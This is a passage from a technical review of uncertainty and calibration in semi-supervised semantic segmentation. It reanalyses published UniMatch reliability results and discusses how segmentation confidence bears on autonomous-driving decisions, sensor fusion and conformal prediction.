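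The method uses both signals to divide each image's pixels into two groups. The most reliable pixels get full weight in the loss, and the others get less the further they are from the reliable group. The method also hides patches of reliable pixels, so the student must infer them from more difficult surroundings. With ResNet backbones on Pascal VOC, it beat UniMatchV1 by 1.0 to 2.4 points of mIoU, depending on the number of annotated images, and the best earlier method by 0.1 to 1.1. Those gains include the effect of hiding patches. The evaluation uses mIoU, so it doesn't show whether the final network's confidence became more trustworthy.

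In *Beyond Confidence*, Sun, Mai and colleagues use the network's internal features to judge pseudo-labels instead. They collect examples of probably correct and probably wrong pseudo-labels, then score each new pixel by its similarity to both sets. Adding this score to three existing methods improved their results on Pascal VOC, Cityscapes and COCO.

### Medical scans and the choice of checkpoint

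Li and Qin (ICML 2026) look for disagreement between predictions. Their network for 3D scans has one encoder and two different decoders, plus a teacher version of each decoder. Confidence is the highest class probability after averaging all four predictions. Uncertainty is the difference between the two decoders' probabilities and between their internal features. Only voxels with high confidence and low uncertainty provide pseudo-labels, and extra training concentrates on the rest.

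The experiments used scans of the left atrium, the pancreas and brain tumours, with 10% or 20% of the training scans annotated and five seeds per setting. The median Dice score at the end of training was 0.4 to 1.9 points higher than the best earlier end-of-training result in three of the six settings, and 0.2 to 0.4 points lower in the other three. The metrics, Dice and two distances between surfaces, measure accuracy. The results don't establish that the method corrects overconfidence, since two decoders with a shared encoder can also agree on the same mistake.

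Li and Qin also criticize how methods are evaluated. Several of these datasets have no separate validation set, and they say that some studies use the test set to choose the best checkpoint, the saved version of the network with the highest score. Later researchers then have to do the same to compete. Li and Qin therefore report both the best and the last checkpoint, and label earlier results by which one was used. Several earlier methods in their comparison are labeled as reporting the best checkpoint, but that label alone doesn't prove that a study chose it on test data.

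Choosing the best checkpoint can also hide confirmation bias. In one of Tarubinga's Pascal runs, a network trained with a threshold that adapted to each class reached an mIoU of 84.1% after four epochs, then fell to 77.9% by epoch 24. The averaged teacher's mIoU fell slightly more than the student's. A calibration score from epoch 4 would not measure the network at epoch 24, so studies of pseudo-labels should also report accuracy and calibration for the last checkpoint.

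## What the comparison of UniMatch with supervised training shows

The claim that semi-supervised training improves accuracy but reduces reliability comes mainly from one study. Landgraf and colleagues compared UniMatch with ordinary supervised training on Cityscapes and Pascal VOC, and concluded that semi-supervised methods often have this effect. Their figures support part of the conclusion, but two of the published measures are inconsistent with each other, and the most likely reason would change what the main result means.

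### Fifty networks

The supervised and UniMatch networks used the same annotated images, and UniMatch also used the other training images without their labels. On Cityscapes, the annotated share ranged from 1/30 of the training set (about 100 images) to 1/2 (about 1,490). On Pascal VOC, the number of annotated images ranged from 92 to 1,464. Five amounts of annotation per dataset and the five combinations below give 50 trained networks.

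| | ResNet-101 | DINOv2 ViT-S | DINOv2 ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | no | yes | yes |
| UniMatchV1 | yes | no | no |
| UniMatchV2 | no | yes | yes |

Each network got the four scores that the equally weighted RSS combines, with each image's median entropy as the threshold.

### Cityscapes

These are the results for ViT-B. In each cell, the supervised network comes first and UniMatchV2 second.

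| Annotated share | 1/30 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU | 0.788 / 0.807 | 0.811 / 0.839 | 0.829 / 0.840 | 0.840 / 0.847 | 0.846 / 0.848 |
| ECE | 0.020 / 0.019 | 0.025 / 0.025 | 0.018 / 0.022 | 0.015 / 0.015 | 0.011 / 0.011 |
| p(acc\|cer) | 0.926 / 0.890 | 0.942 / 0.870 | 0.942 / 0.873 | 0.908 / 0.857 | 0.905 / 0.852 |
| p(unc\|inacc) | 0.794 / 0.673 | 0.842 / 0.586 | 0.835 / 0.586 | 0.709 / 0.533 | 0.698 / 0.515 |
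| RSS | 0.864 / 0.822 | 0.888 / 0.789 | 0.892 / 0.790 | 0.848 / 0.763 | 0.845 / 0.754 |

UniMatchV2 has a higher mIoU but a lower RSS than supervised training in every column. Calibration contributes almost nothing to the RSS gap, because the ECEs are equal in three columns and never differ by more than 0.004. Depending on the share of labels, p(unc|inacc) accounts for 88% to 95% of the gap.

The last column is the cleanest comparison because both networks have practically the same mIoU and ECE, so a difference in uncertainty can't be explained by the more accurate network being left with harder errors. The supervised network marks 70% of its errors as uncertain, while UniMatchV2 marks only 51.5%, close to the 50% expected if entropy were uninformative.

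UniMatchV2 apparently makes more confident mistakes as the number of annotated images grows, even though its mIoU rises. Both of its uncertainty scores fall. Half of all pixels are certain by definition, so the drop in p(acc|cer) from 0.890 to 0.852 means that the share of all pixels that are both certain and wrong rose from 5.5% to 7.4%.

The smaller ViT-S gives the same ranking, with supervised training ahead on RSS at every share of labels. Here UniMatchV2 is also less well calibrated at four of the five shares, with an ECE 0.004 to 0.013 higher. The exception is the largest share, where the supervised network's ECE rises from 0.013 to 0.036. The 0.036 may be a copying error, since it is exactly the network's published ECE in fog, although the published RSS was evidently computed from it.

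### Pascal VOC

On Pascal VOC, UniMatchV2 has the higher RSS in all ten comparisons. The table again shows the ViT-B results, with the supervised network first. Its last row is the harmonic mean of the three measures other than mIoU, computed from the published values.

| Annotated images | 92 | 183 | 366 | 732 | 1,464 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU | 0.765 / 0.862 | 0.824 / 0.873 | 0.854 / 0.892 | 0.876 / 0.900 | 0.886 / 0.903 |
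| ECE | 0.038 / 0.030 | 0.026 / 0.022 | 0.019 / 0.020 | 0.018 / 0.018 | 0.017 / 0.016 |
| p(acc\|cer) | 0.979 / 0.980 | 0.984 / 0.981 | 0.989 / 0.987 | 0.989 / 0.988 | 0.989 / 0.989 |
| p(unc\|inacc) | 0.959 / 0.954 | 0.973 / 0.945 | 0.979 / 0.961 | 0.981 / 0.972 | 0.983 / 0.977 |
| RSS | 0.907 / 0.939 | 0.934 / 0.942 | 0.947 / 0.953 | 0.954 / 0.959 | 0.958 / 0.962 |
| Without mIoU | 0.967 / 0.968 | 0.977 / 0.968 | 0.983 / 0.976 | 0.984 / 0.981 | 0.985 / 0.983 |

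When mIoU is left out of RSS, UniMatchV2 leads only with 92 annotated images, and only by 0.001. Its wins on RSS therefore come from accuracy and are not evidence that its confidence is more trustworthy. There is also little evidence that its confidence is less trustworthy, since supervised training leads by at most 0.009 in the last row.

Across both datasets and both DINOv2 sizes, UniMatchV2 had a higher ECE than its supervised counterpart in 6 of 20 comparisons, a lower ECE in 9 and the same ECE in 5. These data therefore show no general trade-off for calibration, although the study's conclusion describes UniMatchV2 as often less calibrated.

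### Fog and rain

Landgraf and colleagues also tested the Cityscapes-trained DINOv2 networks on images with artificial fog and rain, without further training. Here are the ViT-B results for the strongest fog (β = 0.02) and rain (Rainy₃) they used, with the supervised network first.

| Annotated share | 1/30 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog: mIoU | 0.656 / 0.686 | 0.666 / 0.759 | 0.710 / 0.760 | 0.723 / 0.754 | 0.728 / 0.758 |
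| Fog: ECE | 0.060 / 0.049 | 0.084 / 0.039 | 0.053 / 0.036 | 0.046 / 0.037 | 0.040 / 0.031 |
| Fog: p(unc\|inacc) | 0.840 / 0.721 | 0.852 / 0.582 | 0.834 / 0.596 | 0.760 / 0.580 | 0.736 / 0.578 |
| Fog: RSS | 0.823 / 0.795 | 0.825 / 0.762 | 0.844 / 0.770 | 0.825 / 0.760 | 0.818 / 0.761 |
| Rain: mIoU | 0.578 / 0.608 | 0.625 / 0.682 | 0.651 / 0.701 | 0.661 / 0.697 | 0.652 / 0.698 |
| Rain: ECE | 0.030 / 0.025 | 0.045 / 0.028 | 0.028 / 0.024 | 0.022 / 0.020 | 0.017 / 0.013 |
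| Rain: p(unc\|inacc) | 0.843 / 0.757 | 0.862 / 0.628 | 0.867 / 0.631 | 0.783 / 0.601 | 0.649 / 0.600 |
| Rain: RSS | 0.802 / 0.791 | 0.825 / 0.772 | 0.842 / 0.780 | 0.822 / 0.767 | 0.771 / 0.767 |

UniMatchV2's accuracy advantage over supervised training is larger in fog and rain than on clear images. With half of the labels, its lead in mIoU grows from 0.002 on clear images to 0.030 in fog and 0.046 in rain. This is probably the study's best argument for semi-supervised training. Both altered sets consist of Cityscapes images with added fog or rain. The rainy set covers only a small selection of scenes, so it is hard to say how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the rain itself, but comparing the two networks is still fair because both are tested on the same images.

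Except with ViT-S, UniMatchV2 also has a lower ECE than supervised training in every column. With ViT-S in fog, its ECE is lower for the three smallest shares of labels and higher for the other two. Its p(unc|inacc) is below the supervised value at every share of labels, for both model sizes and in both kinds of weather.

Landgraf and colleagues call UniMatchV2 more robust because its RSS drops less. With ViT-B, its RSS never dropped by more than 0.031, while that of the supervised networks dropped by up to 0.074. But a network whose p(unc|inacc) is already close to 0.5 can't drop much further on that measure, and the supervised ViT-B still has the higher RSS in all ten columns. With ViT-S, UniMatchV2 has the higher RSS in three of the ten, once by only 0.001.

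Two pictures illustrate the results. In the foggy one, both networks mislabel a region on the left as a building, but only the supervised network is uncertain there. Being wrong without being uncertain, as UniMatchV2 is here, is the failure that matters for a car. The rainy picture is a weaker example because UniMatchV2 finds the bus and is less uncertain, as a correct network should be, while the supervised network misses the bus and is uncertain about it.

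Another oddity in the rain results is that mIoU fell and p(acc|cer) rose in all 20 comparisons with ordinary Cityscapes. For UniMatchV2 with half of the labels, mIoU fell by 15 points, but the share of pixels that were both wrong and certain also fell, from 7.4% to 4.6%. This could happen if the rain images showed easier scenes and the models badly missed a few buses, but together with the drift in UniMatchV2's scores on clear images, it is a reason to check the numbers more closely.

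### More confident errors than the network should have

The earlier equation for a median threshold also gives the error rate that a pair of published scores implies. With a for p(acc|cer), q for p(unc|inacc) and counts pooled over images, it is

e = (1 − a) / (2(1 − q))

The share of pixels that are wrong and certain is (1 − a) / 2. These are some of the results for ViT-B:

| UniMatchV2 network | mIoU | Wrong and certain | Implied error rate |
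|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, 1/8 of labels | 0.840 | 6.4% | 15% |
| Cityscapes, 1/2 of labels | 0.848 | 7.4% | 15% |
| Same network in strongest rain | 0.698 | 4.6% | 12% |
| Pascal VOC, 183 images | 0.873 | 1.0% | 17% |
| Pascal VOC, 1,464 images | 0.903 | 0.6% | 24% |

An error rate of 15% looks far too high for a network with an mIoU of about 0.85, and 24% on Pascal VOC looks impossible. However, a high mIoU alone doesn't rule out a high error rate. For example, if road covers 40% of the pixels and building 20%, a network that swaps the two on 15% of all pixels but labels the other 17 classes perfectly still has an mIoU of about 0.95. But no working network behaves like that, because large classes are usually the easiest.

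Measured error rates are much lower. The best of the older networks in Mukhoti and Gal's 2018 Cityscapes study mislabelled 3.5% of pixels. For a closer comparison, Tarubinga trained DINOv2-B with the UniMatchV2 recipe on one eighth of the Cityscapes labels and got an mIoU of 0.840, the same as in the table above. That network gave 92.4% of pixels a confidence of at least 0.95, and 98.4% of those were correct. Even if every remaining pixel were wrong, the total error rate would be 9.1%. On Pascal VOC with 183 images, the same calculation gives at most 3.7%.

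Tarubinga's figures also give a direct estimate of p(acc|cer). Wrong pixels with confidence above 0.95 make up 1.5% of all pixels. The half of all pixels with the lowest entropy almost certainly have confidence above 0.95, so at most 3% of them can be wrong. p(acc|cer) should therefore be at least 0.97, but the published value is 0.873.

ECE provides another check, because a network's mean confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE. If UniMatchV2 mislabelled 17% of the Pascal pixels and had an ECE of 0.022, its mean confidence would be at most 0.85. In Tarubinga's version, 97.8% of pixels had a confidence of at least 0.95, which puts the mean above 0.92.

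Tarubinga's networks are not the same ones, and the measurements come from only 200 validation images per dataset. But unusual training is unlikely to be the problem, because the UniMatchV2 accuracies that Landgraf and colleagues report for ViT-B are within 0.6 points of the method's originally published values on all nine splits that Tarubinga lists. The problem is more likely to be in how the two uncertainty scores were computed or averaged.

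### Averaging explains Pascal VOC but not Cityscapes

If the study computed both scores for each image and then took the mean, the published pair for 1,464 images could occur with a true error rate of only 2.8%. Suppose that in 92 of 100 images, 1% of the pixels are wrong, all in the uncertain half. In the other 8, the network mislabels a whole object, so 24% of the pixels are wrong, and 29% of these errors are in the certain half. The mean p(acc|cer) is then 0.989 and the mean p(unc|inacc) is 0.977, which match the published values.

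In this case, the formula gives an average error rate in which images with many missed errors count most. Segmentations of photographs with one large object are often either nearly right or badly wrong, so Pascal VOC is the kind of dataset where this would happen. The high implied error rates there may be harmless.

Averaging over images doesn't explain the inconsistency in the Cityscapes numbers. It changes the mean of p(unc|inacc), but if all images have about the same number of scored pixels, the mean of p(acc|cer) is the same as the pooled value. That still leaves 7.4% of pixels both wrong and certain, about twice the usual percentage for all wrong pixels.

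Tied entropies don't explain this either. If many pixels have an entropy of exactly zero and the code treats ties as certain, the certain group covers more than half of the image, and an error rate of one in seven means even more errors. If the code treats them as uncertain, one in seven of the lowest-entropy pixels must be wrong, which is even stranger. Removing unlabelled pixels only after computing the median also makes little difference. If they cover 10% of the image, the 7.4% changes to between 6.6% and 8.2%.

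### Were unlabelled pixels counted as wrong?

The best explanation is that the two uncertainty scores counted unlabelled pixels as errors. About 10% of Cityscapes pixels have no valid class. A predicted class can never match the code for "no label", so a script that only compares the prediction with the mask marks all these pixels as inaccurate.

The table shows what would happen to the two ViT-B networks trained on half of the labels if both were equally good at flagging their real errors. The first four rows are assumptions chosen to meet that condition.

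| | Supervised | UniMatchV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors, share of all pixels | 5% | 5% |
| Real errors in the uncertain half | 90% | 90% |
| Unlabelled pixels, share of all pixels | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Unlabelled pixels in the certain half | 40% | 66% |
| Resulting p(acc\|cer) | 0.906 | 0.851 |
| Published p(acc\|cer) | 0.905 | 0.852 |
| Resulting p(unc\|inacc) | 0.697 | 0.521 |
| Published p(unc\|inacc) | 0.698 | 0.515 |

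The published gap appears almost exactly, although the networks differ only in how certain they are about pixels that have no correct answer: the bonnet of the recording car, the strip at the edge of the image and objects outside the class list. Other assumptions could produce the same scores, so the agreement doesn't prove that this happened, but it shows that the study's main result could arise without any difference in how well the networks detect real errors.

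This difference is also to be expected from how the two kinds of training handle the bonnet. In annotated images, the loss excludes the bonnet, so a supervised network never learns a class for it. Unannotated images have no mask marking which pixels to exclude. If the teacher confidently predicts that the bonnet is car or road, that prediction becomes a pseudo-label, and the student learns to make it confidently too. This fits the earlier example in which UniMatchV2 confidently predicted people in an unlabelled region.

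Counting unlabelled pixels as errors would also explain several other patterns. Across all 25 networks tested on clear Cityscapes images, the implied error rate stays between 15% and 18%, although mIoU ranges from 0.727 to 0.848, as one would expect if most of the pixels counted as errors were the same every time. Adding training labels would lower UniMatchV2's p(unc|inacc) because the real errors, which are mostly uncertain, would become fewer while the unlabelled pixels remained. On Pascal VOC, the unlabelled pixels are mostly thin borders around objects, where any network is uncertain, so counting them as errors would not hurt the scores of either kind of training much.

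The car's bonnet might explain why UniMatchV2's RSS swung so widely during training on Cityscapes. It covers about 6% of an average image and makes up more than a third of all pixels that would count as wrong. If its entropy moves from just above the median to just below it, p(unc|inacc) drops by more than 0.3 without a change in any real prediction. On Pascal VOC, where there is no bonnet, RSS fluctuated much less in training with 183 annotated images, rising from about 0.92 to 0.95 as mIoU rose from 0.80 to 0.88.

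The rain results fit less well. They imply an error rate of only 11% to 13% for UniMatchV2's ViT-B. The bonnet and the edge strip account for about 7%, which leaves 4% to 6% for real errors and all other unlabelled objects. That is possible if the selected scenes have few such objects, but it is low for a network with an mIoU of 0.70 or less.

The hypothesis also requires the study to have excluded unlabelled pixels from mIoU and ECE but not from the split at the median entropy. If mIoU and ECE had counted these pixels as errors, ECE would be several times higher and mIoU would not match the published values so closely. This difference in treatment is plausible because standard functions for mIoU and ECE usually have a setting for pixels to ignore, while a split at the median entropy often needs custom code.

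All of this is inferred from rounded numbers. Landgraf and colleagues' project page has the abstract, the conclusion and the citation, and there seems to be no public code, corrected version or reply that would settle the question. Anyone with the trained networks could do so in an afternoon by computing pixel accuracy and recalculating the two scores without the unlabelled pixels.

### One run, one method, two backbones

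Even if the scoring is correct, the tables give only one value per network, which limits what one can conclude. Tarubinga ran UniMatchV2's recipe three times on Pascal VOC with 183 images, and the results had a spread of 1.8 points of mIoU. Differences of 0.2 or 0.7 points, as on Cityscapes with half or a quarter of the labels, are therefore too small to call a gain. With half of the labels, UniMatchV2 was less reliable and had hardly any advantage in accuracy on clear images.

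The difference in p(unc|inacc) is much harder to attribute to chance. UniMatchV2 has the lower value in all ten matched pairs on Cityscapes. If the pairs were independent and each method were equally likely to have the lower value, this would happen about once in a thousand times. Repeated runs would still help estimate the size of the gap, but they would not rule out a scoring error, which would affect every run in the same way.

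The choice of checkpoint adds uncertainty to the comparison. The UniMatchV2 run with one sixteenth of the labels peaked at an RSS of 0.91, above the finished supervised network's 0.888, but ended at 0.789. There is no curve of RSS over the course of supervised training, so it isn't clear whether the supervised score was equally unstable. Li and Qin's call in *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results* for final-checkpoint results over multiple runs applies here as well.

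UniMatchV1 and UniMatchV2 use different backbones, ResNet-101 and DINOv2, which confounds the comparison between them. On Cityscapes, UniMatchV1 has a lower mIoU and a higher ECE at every share of labels, but a higher p(unc|inacc) at four of the five, where the largest gap is 0.778 for UniMatchV1 against 0.586 for UniMatchV2. UniMatchV2 is therefore more accurate but usually less likely to be uncertain where it is wrong. The study can't show whether the method or the backbone causes this, because it has no supervised ResNet-101 and no UniMatchV1 on DINOv2.

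The same group (Landgraf, Huber and colleagues, 2025) had already compared UniMatchV1 with a supervised ResNet-101 on other data in *Evaluation of Semi-supervised Semantic Segmentation*. They used heart scans, two sets of aerial and satellite images of changing buildings, and T-LESS, a set of images of textureless industrial parts. UniMatch improved accuracy greatly where labels were scarce. With labelled scans from one patient, it raised the Dice score for heart structures from 50.1% to 86.7%. On T-LESS, UniMatch with 685 labelled images reached an mIoU of 71.9%, while supervised training on all of the roughly 88,000 images reached 65.6%. The accuracy gain therefore extends well beyond street scenes and holds when both methods use the same backbone, but the study didn't measure calibration or uncertainty.

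The reliability study covers two versions of one method, and both use the teacher's top class as a hard label. Methods that use soft pseudo-labels or check pseudo-labels against annotated images could behave differently. A conclusion about "semi-supervised methods" is therefore too broad.

It is also unclear whether the ranking on Cityscapes depends on the choice of threshold. The group's earlier *A Comparative Study on Multi-task Uncertainty Quantification in Semantic Segmentation* found that the threshold changes the scores considerably, but in a way that doesn't depend on the model. If that also holds here, the ranking would be the same at a different threshold. However, the earlier study tested networks that predict classes and depth together, so its finding may not apply. A threshold-free score such as AUROC would be a better test than extrapolating from that study.

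### What others have found since

No independent replication of the comparison seems to exist. Tarubinga cites the study as an audit of UniMatchV2 and reproduces the method's accuracy, but doesn't compare its uncertainty with that of a supervised DINOv2 network. Liu and Liu begin by observing that correct and wrong predictions overlap heavily at high confidence in semi-supervised segmentation. A low p(unc|inacc) would indicate the same problem, but without a supervised comparison, the observation doesn't show that semi-supervised training causes it.

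The closest work to a follow-up is *The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf and Ulrich, 2026), by two members of the original team. They examined whether CutMix was responsible for the poor reliability by testing it with DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer under familiar and changed conditions. CutMix had little effect on accuracy but consistently improved reliability, most of all under changed conditions. If it does the same inside UniMatch, something else must cause the poor reliability, most likely the pseudo-labels. This would hold under either reading of the Cityscapes numbers, since pseudo-labels can make a network confident both in its real errors and in its predictions for the bonnet.

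### Which trade-off survives

The results don't support the broad claim that semi-supervised training makes models more accurate but less reliable. Semi-supervised training improved calibration about as often as it worsened it, and the losses in uncertainty quality on Pascal VOC were small. In fog and rain, the larger UniMatchV2 network was both more accurate and better calibrated than the supervised one.

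A narrower claim does hold up. On Cityscapes, UniMatchV2 gave low entropy to more of the pixels that the study counted as wrong than supervised networks with the same backbone did, at both sizes and at every share of labels. If those pixels were real errors, this is a serious fault that neither mIoU nor ECE reveals. If many of them were unlabelled, the finding is about how the network behaves in regions without labels. Certainty about the car's own bonnet is harmless, because its position is fixed and a system can mask it out, but certainty about people who may not be there could be harmful. The published scores don't separate these two cases.

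## What a driving system can do with a confidence value

When the road ahead looks clear, a car can continue or brake. Suppose needless braking costs 1, a collision costs 1,000, and braking always prevents the collision. If p is the probability that the road is clear, continuing has an expected cost of 1,000 · (1 − p). Braking has an expected cost of p, because it is needless only when the road is clear. Continuing is cheaper if

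1,000 · (1 − p) < p, or p > 1,000 / 1,001 ≈ 0.999

So the car should continue only if the road is at least 99.9% likely to be clear.

Suppose a model assigns 99.95% confidence to the road being clear in situations where it is clear 99% of the time. Based on that confidence, the expected loss is 0.5 for continuing and about 1 for braking, so the car continues. The actual expected loss from continuing is 10 per decision.

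The stated and real probabilities differ by only 0.0095. If every prediction in a test set had this gap, the ECE would be 0.0095, which is good by published standards. ECE counts a gap the same wherever it occurs, but for the car a gap matters only if the two probabilities lie on opposite sides of 99.9%.

| Stated | Real | Gap | Decision | Expected cost | Cost of the best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
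| 99.95% | 99.95% | 0 | continue | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 99.95% | 99% | 0.0095 | continue | 10 | 1.0 |
| 98.5% | 99.99% | 0.0149 | brake | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 95% | 70% | 0.25 | brake | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The third model has a larger gap than the second but does a tenth of the harm, because its error makes the car drive too cautiously. The fourth has by far the largest gap but does no harm.

mIoU can't reveal the problem because it doesn't use the probabilities. With two classes, a temperature of 1.65 lowers a confidence of 99.95% to 99%, which changes the decision from continuing to braking but doesn't change the mIoU.

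The result depends on the assumed penalties. If the penalty for a collision is only 100, the threshold is 99.0%, and continuing at a real probability of 99% carries practically the same expected penalty as braking. If it is 10,000, the threshold is 99.99%, so the car brakes even at a stated probability of 99.95%. An overconfident model leads to the wrong decision when the threshold falls between the stated probability and the true one.

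Checking such a high probability also takes a lot of data. Showing with 95% confidence that a model is wrong in at most 0.1% of the cases it classifies as clear requires about 3,000 independent cases without a failure. A perfect record on all 500 Cityscapes validation images would only show that the failure rate is below about 0.6%.

The network's output also doesn't give p directly, because confidence describes one pixel, while p describes the whole stretch of road the car is about to use. Suppose that stretch covers 20,000 pixels, each labelled road with a well-calibrated confidence of 99.95%. If errors always occurred on all the pixels at once, the probability that every label is right would be 99.95%. If they occurred independently, it would be 0.005%. Real errors come in clusters, so the true probability lies between these two values, but the calibration of single pixels doesn't determine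 where.

### Equal pixel counts, unequal hazards

*Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Knoll and Liao, 2021) uses the example of a camera whose 1,080 pixel rows cover a height of 10 metres at a distance of 50 metres, so each pixel covers 0.93 cm. A model that misses a person 1.75 metres tall and half a metre wide at that distance gets about 10,000 pixels wrong. A model that draws a kerb 10 pixels too far to one side, over a length of 1,000 pixels, also gets 10,000 pixels wrong, but at 50 metres the kerb is off by only 9 cm. Both errors have the same effect on pixel accuracy, and on ECE if the confidences match. mIoU falls more when the model misses the person because people cover fewer pixels than road, but it doesn't account for how dangerous the error is.

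Cheng and colleagues propose a test that ignores harmless errors and then looks for dense clusters among the rest:

1. Discard errors outside a critical region. They use the bottom centre of the image, 70% of its height and 60% of its width.
2. Discard errors on the edge of an object if the predicted class is the one on the other side of the edge. This assumes that the planner keeps a sufficient safety margin.
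3. Slide square windows over the image, and call the image unsafe if at least half of the pixels in any window are wrong. The smallest window is 20 × 20 pixels.

Larger windows need checking too, because the highest error density can rise with window size. In one of their examples, no 2 × 2 window has more than one wrong pixel out of four, but a 3 × 3 window has four out of nine.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the test with two Cityscapes images. One fails with a pixel accuracy of about 86%, and the other passes with about 84%. Accuracy and the test can therefore disagree, but two images can't show which better predicts an accident. Under their settings, a missed pedestrian 8 pixels wide fills at most 160 of the 400 pixels in the smallest window, so the image passes, although they suggest tall, narrow windows for thin objects. The test also treats a car labelled as a bus the same as a car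 labelled as road, and it doesn't use confidence.

### Does better segmentation prevent collisions?

The most direct evidence comes from *Reinforced Wasserstein Training for Severity-Aware Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which changes the training loss so that it penalizes dangerous confusions more than harmless ones. For each pixel, the loss multiplies the probability of each wrong class by the severity of that mistake and adds up the results.

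Suppose two predictions for a car pixel both give car a probability of 0.6. The first gives 0.3 to bus and 0.1 to road, and the second gives 0.1 to bus and 0.3 to road. Ordinary cross-entropy is 0.51 for both. With a severity of 1 for bus and 5 for road, the new loss is 0.8 for the first and 1.6 for the second.

They tested the result in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a driving policy that used the segmentation network's internal features. These are the average distances in kilometres between collisions, before and after the extra training:

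| Collision with | Training conditions | New town | New weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 12.6 → 30.4 | 2.5 → 7.8 | 9.2 → 28.3 |
| Car | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.4 → 2.8 | 0.8 → 4.3 |
| Static object | 0.5 → 1.4 | 0.3 → 1.0 | 0.3 → 1.3 |

They also put a retrained network into somebody else's driving system, which added a depth camera. The distance per collision rose from 12.4 to 20.7 km, and the average speed more than doubled. This is a better test because the driving system wasn't built around the new loss. However, the reported distances driven were only 31.9 and 47.5 km. If these are totals, as the paper defines them, each version had only two or three collisions, which is far too few to establish a difference.

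The cause of the gains is also unclear. The new loss raised mIoU by about 10 points for two older networks on Cityscapes, so the cars may have driven better because the masks were more accurate. The severities are also less tied to danger than their name suggests. During training in the simulator, Liu and colleagues gradually replaced the hand-set values with distances between the classes' features inside the network. These distances measure how much the network's features for a car and a road differ, not how dangerous it is to confuse them. Liu and colleagues didn't measure calibration.

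Other studies support weaker versions of the link. In *PLOP* (2020), a trajectory planner trained without segmentation as an additional task drove worse in simulation, making steering errors in sharp turns and a roundabout. This suggests that learning segmentation helps a planner, but it doesn't show that a higher mIoU would help further. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020) reports fewer simulated collisions when the planner used a map of which kinds of road user might occupy each place, instead of separate predicted trajectories. That system uses lidar, and the study compares two ways of representing traffic.

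Of these driving studies, only *UAP-BEV* (2023) tests uncertainty directly. Its planner allows for errors in the estimated distance to the nearest obstacle, which it gets from a bird's-eye view built from camera images. The planner's collision rate in the CARLA simulator fell to zero. But replacing only the baseline's trajectory optimiser, without modelling uncertainty, had already reduced collisions substantially, so the uncertainty modelling explains only the rest of the drop. The paper's other test, on recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset, can't measure avoided collisions because the car's path is fixed in advance.

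Another option is to judge perception errors by their effect on the driving decision. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) measures how an error changes the difference in the planner's expected reward between two actions. In one example, a car that drives on would hit a traffic cone with a probability of 2/3, and hard braking is better by 5/3 of a point. A faulty perception system estimates this probability as almost 1, which raises the advantage of braking to 5 points. The perception error is large, but the car brakes either way. The reasoning is the same as in the cost table, but it requires a planner with explicit rewards, which a segmentation benchmark doesn't have.

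Research on planners gives another reason not to infer safety from an accuracy score. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found that the squared error in predicting an expert's driving actions was very weakly correlated with driving quality. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.36 between trajectory error and driving score among newer planners, with a p-value of 0.43. That p-value implies a sample of only about seven planners, so the comparison could have missed a fairly strong relationship. A score from the NAVSIM benchmark, which rates the consequences of a planned trajectory, had a correlation of 0.90 with driving score across eight planners, though the planner that ranked third on the NAVSIM score came fifth in simulated driving.

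Weighting errors by uncertainty may help offline metrics predict driving performance. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), it raised the correlation with driving results in CARLA by 13%. However, that paper measured the errors of driving policies, and segmentation scores are less directly related to driving. There seems to be no comparable study that correlates mIoU, ECE or RSS with collisions across many networks.

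### Can other sensors absorb the errors?

A car may combine several sensors, track objects over time and have an independent emergency brake, so it doesn't have to act on one camera image. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, accounts for this in its model of how errors spread. In the model, an upstream error reaches the planner only if it changes something the planner uses, such as the existence, position or class of an obstacle. Later stages can then dampen the error, pass it on or amplify it. These rules are plausible assumptions rather than measured frequencies. Under them, many wrong pixels would never affect the car's movement.

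In the cost example, the road was blocked in 1% of the cases that the camera called clear. If a lidar finds 95% of those obstacles and the car brakes for them, an obstacle remains in about 0.05% of the cases that both sensors call clear. Continuing then costs 0.5, less than braking, so with the lidar, the camera's overconfidence no longer leads to the wrong decision. But if fog affects both sensors and the lidar finds only half of the obstacles the camera missed, continuing costs about 5. The decision therefore depends on the lidar's detection rate for obstacles the camera missed, which can be much lower than its average rate.

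Overconfidence can also distort the result of combining sensors. Suppose a system multiplies the odds from both sensors, starting from even odds. The camera assigns a 99.95% probability to a clear road, and the lidar assigns only 40%. The combined probability is 99.93%, so the car continues. If the camera had given a calibrated 99%, the result would have been 98.5% and the car would have braked. Tracking has a similar weakness, because ten consecutive frames of the same oddly shaped truck can produce the same mistake ten times.

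There is some practical evidence that sensors complement each other. *Autonomous social robot navigation in unknown urban environments using semantic segmentation* (2022) reports that segmentation recognised glass walls and unsafe paths that lidar couldn't identify, while lidar detected fast obstacles at close range and unfamiliar objects. Combining them completed more outdoor runs than the alternatives. The robot was small and slow, so this is weak evidence about cars. It is reasonable to argue that redundancy absorbs segmentation errors, but supporting that claim requires measuring how often segmentation and the redundant sensors fail together in the actual vehicle.

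### Label sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single label at a pixel with a set of labels and controls how often the true one is missing. Mossina, Dalmau and Andéol, in *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation*, applied it in 2024 to segmentation with many classes. The procedure works with any trained network that outputs class probabilities:

1. Set aside n labelled images that the network hasn't trained on. This is the calibration set.
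2. Choose a loss, which defines what counts as an error, and the highest acceptable average loss, α.
3. Give each pixel every label with a probability of at least 1 − λ. Always include the most probable label.
4. Find the smallest λ for which the average loss R(λ) on the calibration images satisfies the inequality below.
5. Use the same λ on new images.

n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

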